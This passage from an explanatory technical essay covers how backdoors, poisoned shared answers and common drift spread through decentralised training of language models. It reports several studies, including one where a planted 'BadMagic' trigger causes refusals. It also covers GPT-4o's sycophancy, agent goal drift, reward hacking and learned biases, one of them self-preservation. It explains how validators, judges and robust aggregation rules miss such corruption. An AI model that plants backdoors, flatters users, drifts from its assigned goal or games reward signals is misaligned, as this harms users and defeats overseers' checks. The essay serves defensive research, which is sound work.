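where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the sample. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how far the update moves the weights in the one direction that lowers this loss fastest. Suppose that a model has two weights, and that the loss on ordinary text falls when the first one rises but doesn't depend on the second. Updates of (1, 0) and (1, 1) then get the same score. If the second weight affects how the model answers a rare kind of request, the validator has no way of knowing that one of the updates changed it. A real model has billions of weights and so has far more room for such changes. Testing on a new random sample each round helps only if some samples contain text on which the change makes a difference.

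A change in goals might still raise the loss on ordinary text, and the validator would then detect it by accident. The change might also disappear in later training, since Covenant AI tuned the finished model on another 14.8 billion tokens outside the network to make it a chat assistant. No published experiment on Covenant-72B tests either possibility.

*Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from another model of similar size, Qwen2.5 72B. Eight simulated government agencies tuned adapters for the model on different subjects, and one agency tried to plant a backdoor. Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked nearly 90% of the time within 40 rounds, and two more elaborate averaging methods did no better. The model's MMLU score stayed at about 85.8%, where it had started, so this general test of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

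FLock, the system the paper proposes, has a committee of validators score each contribution. With the committee, the backdoor's success rate stayed near zero for all 200 rounds and the MMLU score rose to 86.6%. This is encouraging, but the researchers don't explain what the validators tested. If the validators knew what behaviour to look for, the result is weak evidence about networks whose validators don't. The paper is also a work in progress, and some of its authors work for the company behind FLock.

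FLock's payment rule could discourage a validator from reporting a problem that the others miss. The committee's verdict is an average weighted by stake, the money each validator has put at risk, and validators earn more the closer their scores are to it. If one validator with 60% of the stake gives a corrupted update 0.9, and two with 20% each notice the problem and give the update 0.1, the verdict is 0.58. The validator that missed the problem is closer to the verdict (0.32 away) than the two that noticed it (0.48 away).

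### Corruption through shared answers

Copies can also learn from each other without exchanging weights. In reinforcement learning for language models, a model answers practice questions and training makes its better answers more likely. Several copies can share this work by sending each other the text of their answers, which takes far less data than sending an update. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied what happens when one copy sends corrupted text.

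They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets a reward, here 1 if the final result is right and in the required format and 0 otherwise. The method then computes each answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with getting the result right.

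Suppose four copies, one of them corrupted, each write three answers to a difficult question. The nine answers from the sound copies are all wrong, while the corrupted copy's three are right but contain an irrelevant phrase. The mean reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and each corrupted answer has an advantage of about 1.7. Training reinforces only the answers with the phrase, so the sound copies learn the phrase along with the mathematics. If they had answered most questions correctly, the corrupted text would have had less influence.

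The experiments ran four copies of small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights, one of them malicious, for 100 iterations of answering and training. Within 20 iterations, the corrupted behaviour could appear in more than 60% of the other three copies' answers. The table shows the results for four kinds of corruption and two defences.

| What the corrupted answers contained | Effect on sound copies | Probability check | Judge model |
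|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | Nearly 100% of answers by iteration 40 | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% of answers | Did not stop it | Worked only after about iteration 50 |
| A code library owned by the attacker | Over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than twice as long | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

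Models with 3 billion weights were also vulnerable, although most attacks took longer to succeed. The share of malicious copies mattered most when all copies answered the same questions, and the phrase stopped spreading when that share was very low. When each copy chose its own questions, the false equation spread almost as well with a smaller share of malicious copies, because the malicious copy wrote every answer to the questions it chose.

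In the probability check, each copy runs the answers it receives through its own model and rejects any answer with a token outside the 50 most likely at that point. This rejects unexpected phrases, but a "5" after "2 + 2 =" can pass because a small model gives it a low probability, though not an extremely low one. The check also requires all copies to have the same weights, since an answer that is unlikely for one model may be likely for another.

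The judge was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights that read each answer and cancelled the reward if it found anything wrong or irrelevant. In a separate test, it accepted fewer than 4% of answers with the phrase and fewer than 2% of those with the false equation, but it also rejected about a quarter of good answers. A larger judge with 32 billion weights accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase, often without mentioning the phrase in its criticism. When the researchers had the small models judge the answers themselves, they ended up approving everything, because nothing in training rewarded them for a correct verdict. The researchers didn't adapt any of the attacks to the defences, so an attacker who did might do better than the table shows.

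The result for long answers is the most relevant to drift. The malicious copy queried the model many times and shared the longest answer that earned the full reward. Each answer it shared was correct and came from the model that everyone was training, so only the selection was wrong. A copy that had drifted towards long-winded reasoning would share similar text without any attacker, and neither defence would stop it.

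Krum, the median and the trimmed mean don't apply here because the copies exchange no weights. Adding a step that averages weights robustly would come too late, because the sound copies would already have trained on the same corrupted text and their updates would all contain much the same error. Suppose the text lowers every sound update in the five-copy example by 1, from 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The updates are as close together as before, but their median has fallen from 1.05 to 0.05. Blagoev and colleagues point out that discarding answers with unusual rewards doesn't work either, because the copies need to learn from the rare correct answers early in training.

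### Corruption that travels from neighbour to neighbour

Covenant-72B still has a central point of control, because participants rely on a validator to choose the updates. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, found that no training system was fully decentralized as of mid-2025, though some developers were working towards it. They warn that a fully decentralized network might have no obvious point where anyone could intervene. An operator of jointly tuned chat models can repair the shared model after each average, but a fully decentralized network would have no server to do this.

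Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested how a backdoor spreads among copies that train without a central server. They connected each of 16 copies to three neighbours. In every round, each copy trained an adapter on its own data, sent it to its neighbours, and averaged it with the three it received. One copy tried to plant a backdoor that would make the others refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". It trained on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples and ignored the adapters its neighbours sent.

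Suppose that the corrupted copy's value for one weight is off by 1 and that local training changes nothing. With averaging on a server, all 16 copies would be off by 0.0625 after one round. In this network, the corrupted copy's three neighbours are off by 0.25 and the other twelve copies are unaffected. After the second round, the neighbours are off by 0.3125, and copies two steps away are off by at least 0.0625 even though the corrupted copy has never sent them anything. If the corrupted copy keeps sending the same value and the sound copies' data never correct the error, every copy will eventually be off by 1.

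The backdoor affected behaviour later than this arithmetic might suggest. With Llama 2 7B Chat, the refusal rate among the corrupted copy's neighbours stayed normal for about ten rounds, then climbed above 50% by the end of the 24-round run. As in merging, behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights. An operator who tested the other copies in round 8 would probably have found nothing, although the backdoor was already building up in their adapters.

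The next table gives results for two models and two sets of training data. Success is the share of requests containing the trigger word that the three neighbours refused, averaged over the last three rounds. The last two columns compare the loss on ordinary examples when every adapter was averaged in and when the researchers removed the corrupted ones by hand.

| Model and data | Success, no defence | Success, CHORUS | Loss, no defence | Loss, corrupted adapters removed |
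|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 48.2% | 1.9% | 1.236 | 1.239 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.2% | 1.372 | 1.365 |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 2.2% | 1.375 | 1.386 |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.0% | 1.486 | 1.485 |

In two of the four tests, the loss was slightly lower with the backdoor than without it, perhaps because most of the corrupted copy's training examples were sound and useful. The tests show that a model can acquire a serious backdoor while its loss on ordinary text stays about the same. However, they measured the loss of whole models on a few dozen examples, so they don't show how Gauntlet would have scored each update.

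CHORUS, the defence that limited the spread, tests how each received adapter behaves. In the first test, a copy shows the adapter an example in which a request containing an arbitrary word gets a refusal, then sends a new request with the same word. An adapter trained to refuse on a trigger imitates the example much more readily than a sound adapter does, even though the word is not the real trigger. The copies that received the adapter share their results and vote on whether to reject it.

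The second test looks for a memorized refusal. The copies collect sentences that the adapter tends to produce and measure how much more likely each sentence becomes after the adapter has seen it in an example. For a sentence $y$, they compute

$$r(y) = \frac{\text{increase for the received adapter}}{\text{increase for the receiver's own adapter}}$$

where the increase is in the average log-probability per token. Seeing the sentence makes little difference to an adapter that has already memorized it. In one case, the receiver's own adapter gained 1.07 and the corrupted one −0.08, a ratio of −0.07. CHORUS rejects any adapter with a ratio below 0.1. Corrupted adapters never scored above 0.024 and sound ones never below 0.110, so the threshold separated them completely but with little room to spare.

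Each test missed 8% to 10% of the corrupted adapters in the main setting, but the two together missed none. They rejected at most 4.7% of sound adapters. AlignIns, a filter that compares the signs and directions of updates, rejected more than a third of the sound adapters and missed up to a quarter of the corrupted ones. AlignIns had only three received adapters to compare in each round, and its rule almost always discards the most unusual one, even if it is sound.

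CHORUS made training take three to four times as long. It also protects against only one kind of corruption, because both tests look for refusals and the second works only if there is a fixed sentence to find. A gradual drift in what a copy permits would probably pass. Biswas and colleagues tried an attacker who trained an adapter to pass the first test. That test became unreliable later in the run, but the second still rejected the adapter.

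The vote works only if most of each copy's neighbours are sound, so a copy with three neighbours can have at most one corrupted neighbour. The researchers met this condition in tests with two and three attackers by choosing where to place them, but the operators of a real network can't control which copies become corrupted. If two of the 16 copies were corrupted at random in a network connected like this one, there would be about a 27% chance that some sound copy had both as neighbours.

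## Drift that most copies share

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Every updated copy had the same change, so a test for copies that differ from the rest would not have detected it.

### How user feedback changed GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the change to too much focus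 on short-term feedback.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on pooled feedback and did not average weights from separately trained copies. The case therefore shows how a shared error reaches everyone, but not how averaging affects that error. Averaging would probably not have helped, because if each copy had trained on its own users' ratings, most copies would have learned to be agreeable, so their average would have been agreeable too.

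OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial alone. The combined model also did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But one measure in that trial was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

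The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

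Cursor's live retraining of Composer, described in March 2026 according to Daily Dose of DS, is much faster. At one version every five hours, it would produce about 19 versions in the four days between the start of the GPT-4o rollout and the start of the rollback. Each version would be trained on reactions to the one before. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of an earlier model, Tab, and collect data for the next training step.

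Composer's habit of avoiding risky edits by asking questions was also shared drift, because all its users had the same model. Jackson and colleagues explain that asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they need. Their argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. A programmer soon finds out whether an edit works, but if a chatbot praises a user's bad plan, the user may not discover the problem for months.

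### What averaging does to a common error

Suppose that $d_i$ is how far training has moved one weight of copy $i$ from where it should be. This drift can be divided into two parts:

$$d_i = b + e_i$$

Here $b$ is the part common to all copies, such as the effect of a flawed reward. The individual part, $e_i$, has an average of zero and a variance of $s^2$. The mean drift of $n$ copies is

$$\bar d = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

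If the individual parts are independent, the variance of their mean is $s^2/n$. With $s = 1$, averaging 100 copies reduces the typical error from the individual parts from 1 to 0.1. The common part stays at $b$ however many copies are averaged.

Individual drift may not be fully independent, since some copies will have similar users or read the same web pages. If any two copies' individual parts have a correlation of $r$, with $r$ at least zero, the variance becomes

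$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2\right] = r s^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{n}$$

The second term shrinks as the number of copies grows, but the first does not, so the variance can't fall below $r s^2$. With $s = 1$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the typical error is 0.33 for 100 copies and 0.32 for a million, which is also the typical error for ten fully independent copies.

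Repetition makes the common part more important. Suppose the sound parts of training correct nothing and each round's individual drift is independent of the last. After $T$ rounds the common drift has grown to $bT$, while the typical individual error in the mean is only $s\sqrt{T/n}$. Take 100 copies with $s = 1$ and a common drift of 0.01 per round:

| Rounds | Common drift | Typical individual error in the mean |
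|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

An operator who measured the shared model in the first round would see mostly noise. By the time the common drift was clear, every copy would have it.

### One large error or many small ones

As in the five-copy example, averaging spreads an error without reducing its total. If one of $n$ copies is off by $c$ and the others are correct, all $n$ end up off by $c/n$. Whether spreading the error helps depends on how large an error must be to cause harm.

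Suppose a fleet has 100 copies, and a copy is harmful if it is off by 1 or more. If one copy is off by 50 and the rest have no error, averaging leaves every copy off by 0.5, so the fleet goes from one harmful copy to none. If that copy is off by 200 instead, averaging leaves every copy off by 2, and all 100 are harmful. Averaging makes the whole fleet harmful once the one copy's error reaches 100, which is the number of copies times the threshold.

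Real models have no such exact threshold, but their behaviour can change sharply as their weights change. In one case, a misaligned adapter lost most of its broad misalignment well before its share of a merge reached zero. The threshold example also leaves out later training, which might repair a small error or add to it.

When all the copies have drifted in the same direction, a smaller error in one copy is enough to make the whole fleet harmful. Suppose a flawed reward has moved all 100 copies by 0.6, which is still harmless. One copy then goes wrong by a further 50, which adds 0.5 to the average. The average is off by $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$, and all 100 copies become harmful, although neither error alone would have made the averaged model harmful. An operator can't judge how much damage one corrupted copy could do without knowing how far the fleet has already moved.

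### When the drifted copies are the majority

Robust aggregation rules can make drift that most copies share worse. Suppose ten copies train for a round. Four are sound and send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The other six have drifted in the same way and send −1.2, −1.1, −1.0, −1.0, −0.9 and −0.8. The correct result is the average of the four sound updates, 1.05.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | −0.18 |
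| Trimmed mean, three values cut from each end | −0.45 |
| Median | −0.85 |
| Krum, set to withstand three corrupted copies | −1.0 |

The plain mean comes closest because it still counts the four sound copies. The median lies between the fifth and sixth values, both of which come from drifted copies. Krum scores each update by how close it is to its five nearest neighbours. Each drifted copy has five others close to it, so its score is low; the update −1.0 scores 0.10. A sound copy has only three sound neighbours, so its score includes two distant updates, and the best sound score is 6.27. Multi-Krum, averaging the six updates with the lowest scores, would select exactly the six drifted copies. Robust rules can discard honest minorities even when most copies are sound, but here only the discarded minority has correct information.

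All of this is consistent with the rules' guarantees, which assume that fewer than half the copies are corrupted. If each of ten copies independently has a 10% chance of drifting in a given round, the chance that six or more drift in that round is about one in 6,800. If instead a single cause, such as a bad reward, has a 10% chance of making all ten drift together, each copy's risk is still 10%, but a majority drifts in one round in ten on average.

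Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from the previous round's result. This only delays the problem, because that result moves toward the majority each round. If the previous result was 1.0 and the limit is 0.2, the ten updates give 0.90, which is much better than any rule in the table. But the next round starts from 0.90 and gives 0.83. If the copies keep sending the same updates, the result turns negative after about 23 rounds and eventually settles near −0.8, among the drifted copies.

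### Whether copies of an agent drift alike

Experiments are needed to measure how much of real drift is shared across copies. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift in agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. They gave each agent the role of portfolio manager at a fictional firm and an explicit goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then pressured the agent with news articles and emails that favored the opposite goal but never included an instruction to change goals. The drift score is how much smaller a share of its budget the agent put into stocks serving its assigned goal than it did in a run without this pressure. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

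All four models tested drifted. When the prompt simply stated the goal, average scores over 20 runs were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. So the models drifted towards whichever goal the messages favoured rather than all towards the same one, and the amount of drift varied by model.

The averages also limit how much one model's runs can have differed. Since no score can exceed 1, an average of 0.93 over 20 runs means that at most two runs can have scored below 0.5. Nearly all of that model's drift was shared across its runs, so averaging them would have removed very little of it. An average of 0.51 is less informative because it could come from 20 runs that all drifted halfway, or from about ten that drifted completely and ten that did not drift.

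When all copies drift for the same reason, one remedy can work for all of them. When Arike and colleagues added a reminder that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal, drift under these pressures nearly disappeared. The reminder was less effective when agents first had to pursue a temporary goal and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing the temporary goal for just 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks in all 240 runs that involved a switch.

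The researchers suspected that agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length, and most drift scores fell well below the originals. When they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replaced replies. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. If the suspicion is right, copies with similar histories should tend to drift in similar ways.

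In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, running each ten times. GPT-4o mini still drifted under pressure, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, with its whole history in view. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure, generally drifted further after taking over. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept consistently to the assigned goal.

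If many copies continue from one agent's transcript, its drift can therefore become common to them without any exchange of weights. But the copies would not all respond alike. Most models varied considerably from run to run after the takeover, even though every run started from the same transcript. The transcript added to $b$, but $s^2$ was also large.

A different test produced much more uniform failures. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Agents nearly always followed one goal completely, so a model that failed this test failed in the same way almost every time.

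Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first but were under pressure to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift there after taking over from a drifted agent. Menon and colleagues think this task may be easier because it only involves sorting a queue.

In both studies the drift was in the agent's context and the weights never changed, so neither study can show how weights learned by separate copies would drift. The studies suggest, though, that an operator shouldn't assume drift is only weakly correlated between copies that have the same weights, instructions and kind of history.

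### The case for averaging reward models

Averaging works well against errors that differ between models, and developers use it when training chat models. A reward model is a language model that learns to score answers from pairs in which a person or another model has marked the better one. A chat model trained to score higher often exploits the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

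Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *WARM* by averaging the weights of several reward models into one. They trained the reward models from the same starting model on the same preference data, but varied the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. They then trained a chat model against the averaged reward model. On a summarization task, the resulting model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, delayed the point at which further training made the answers worse.

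People sometimes mark the worse answer as better. In one well-known data set, two people agreed only 72.6% of the time. Every reward model is trained on the same wrong labels, but Ramé and colleagues argue that each run memorizes them in its own way, so averaging the weights dilutes the errors. Averaging keeps what the runs learned in common. Averaging the models' scores instead of their weights doesn't have this effect, because each model still reproduces the wrong label it memorized.

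The method relies on a property that the researchers confirmed in tests on unfamiliar data. For reward models with weights $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ that started from the same pre-trained model, and any mixing weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) \ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

where Acc is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the right answer. The averaged model is thus at least as accurate as its members are on average. If both members are wrong about the same 30% of pairs, though, this property promises no more than 70%.

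That limit matters because people's mistakes are not all random. Ramé and colleagues note that tired or confused labellers tend to fall back on simple criteria, such as length, bullet points or politeness. If a preference for long answers ran through the whole data set, every reward model trained on it would pick up that preference, and averaging the models would keep it.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that averaging the scores of $n$ reward models brings the outcome closer to that of a perfect reward at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, under assumptions they call mild. The individual part shrinks at the same rate in the formula for average drift. If every reward model gave flattering answers the same undeserved bonus, the average would keep the whole bonus, so the result can apply only where the models share no such error.

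### A bias that every reward model learned

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested what happens when preference data contain a common bias. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI", even when it was irrelevant, or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

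When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But because the better answers contained the word, it appeared only in the preferred answer in 41.21% of the preference pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. People who ranked the answers showed the same pattern. A reward model trained on these pairs learned to give higher scores for the word as well as for quality. After reinforcement learning against that reward model, the share of the chat model's answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%.

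Hahm and colleagues then tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist reward hacking, including Ramé and colleagues' averaged model. The win rate is how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from.

| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the bias | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights (WARM) | 100% | Above 90% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |

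With averaged weights, the bias reached 100% and rose faster than under the other two methods. The averaged models had all trained on the same preferences, so they shared the bias, and averaging preserved it. Their high win rate suggests that averaging may have reduced random error in the chat model's training target, which helped the model improve faster but also pick up the bias faster. The other two methods limited the bias but also lost much of the improvement in quality.

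The same thing happened when the researchers repeatedly collected new preferences and retrained the reward model. Only the fifth cycle strongly suppressed the bias, and quality improved more slowly in that cycle. In further tests, the chat model wrote up to 16 answers and a reward model chose the best. Nine other biases grew in these tests, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and an interest in self-preservation.

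The experiment began with a model built to link quality with bias, and Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether such a link arises in ordinary training. When they mixed pairs with this bias into an ordinary data set, even 5% was enough to produce comparable growth.

### Why the reference has to stay outside the pool

Suppose that every copy's update contains the same error $b$. The mean, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all respond in the same way:

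$$F(u_1 + b, \dots, u_n + b) = F(u_1, \dots, u_n) + b$$

where $u_i$ is the update that copy $i$ would have sent without the error. As when sound copies all trained on the same corrupted text, the updates stay as close together as before. A cleverer rule wouldn't solve the problem, because the server would receive the same numbers if there were no error and the right update really were larger by $b$. To tell the two situations apart, it needs something that the drift hasn't moved, such as a saved early version of the model or a set of tests with known right answers.

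The previous version is a poor reference for slow drift. If all copies share a drift of 0.01 per round, each version differs so little from the one before that an operator would reasonably ignore the change, but the hundredth version is off by 1 from the original. OpenAI could return to the previous version of GPT-4o because the change had been sudden. If the fault had built up over a hundred small steps, the previous version would have had nearly the same fault.

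Reinforcement learning often includes a fixed reference already. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's answers become less like those of the model it started from, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the known solution to this problem, in which the trained model gives answer $y$ to request $x$ with a probability proportional to

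$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's probability, $r$ is the reward, and $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that errors in the reward do more damage as $\lambda$ gets smaller.

Suppose the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers, and every reward model wrongly gives flattering answers one extra point. Averaging any number of these reward models leaves the extra point in place, but a stronger penalty (a larger $\lambda$) limits its effect. With $\lambda = 1$, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e$, and the share of flattering answers rises to 23%. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it rises to 86%.

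The penalty no longer limits total drift if the reference moves. Suppose a developer keeps $\lambda$ at 1 but starts each training cycle from the last result and measures the penalty from there. Over four cycles, flattery rises from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69% and then 86%, the same level that a single cycle with $\lambda$ at 0.25 would reach.

Developers who average chat models rather than reward models face the same choice. One method measures the penalty from a running average of the model's own recent weights. It then averages several separately trained models and moves the result part of the way back towards the weights they started from. Moving halfway back halves any drift the models share, which averaging alone cannot do. But if the result becomes the starting point for the next cycle, the remaining half carries over and new drift adds to it.

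Pulling the copies back towards a fixed starting point also undoes some of their useful learning, since distance from the original doesn't distinguish learning from drift. Tests of particular behaviours don't undo learning, but they detect only what someone thought to measure. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's tests because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let behavioural problems block a release, even when user trials look good.

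An independent judge can also fail if it measures the wrong thing. Hahm and colleagues had four outside reward models, which had never seen the biased data, choose among the chat model's answers. All four preferred answers without the word "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. The bias still grew as they chose from more answers, because they were scoring overall quality and the better answers contained the word. Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected bias would separate the bias from quality, but only if someone already suspects it.
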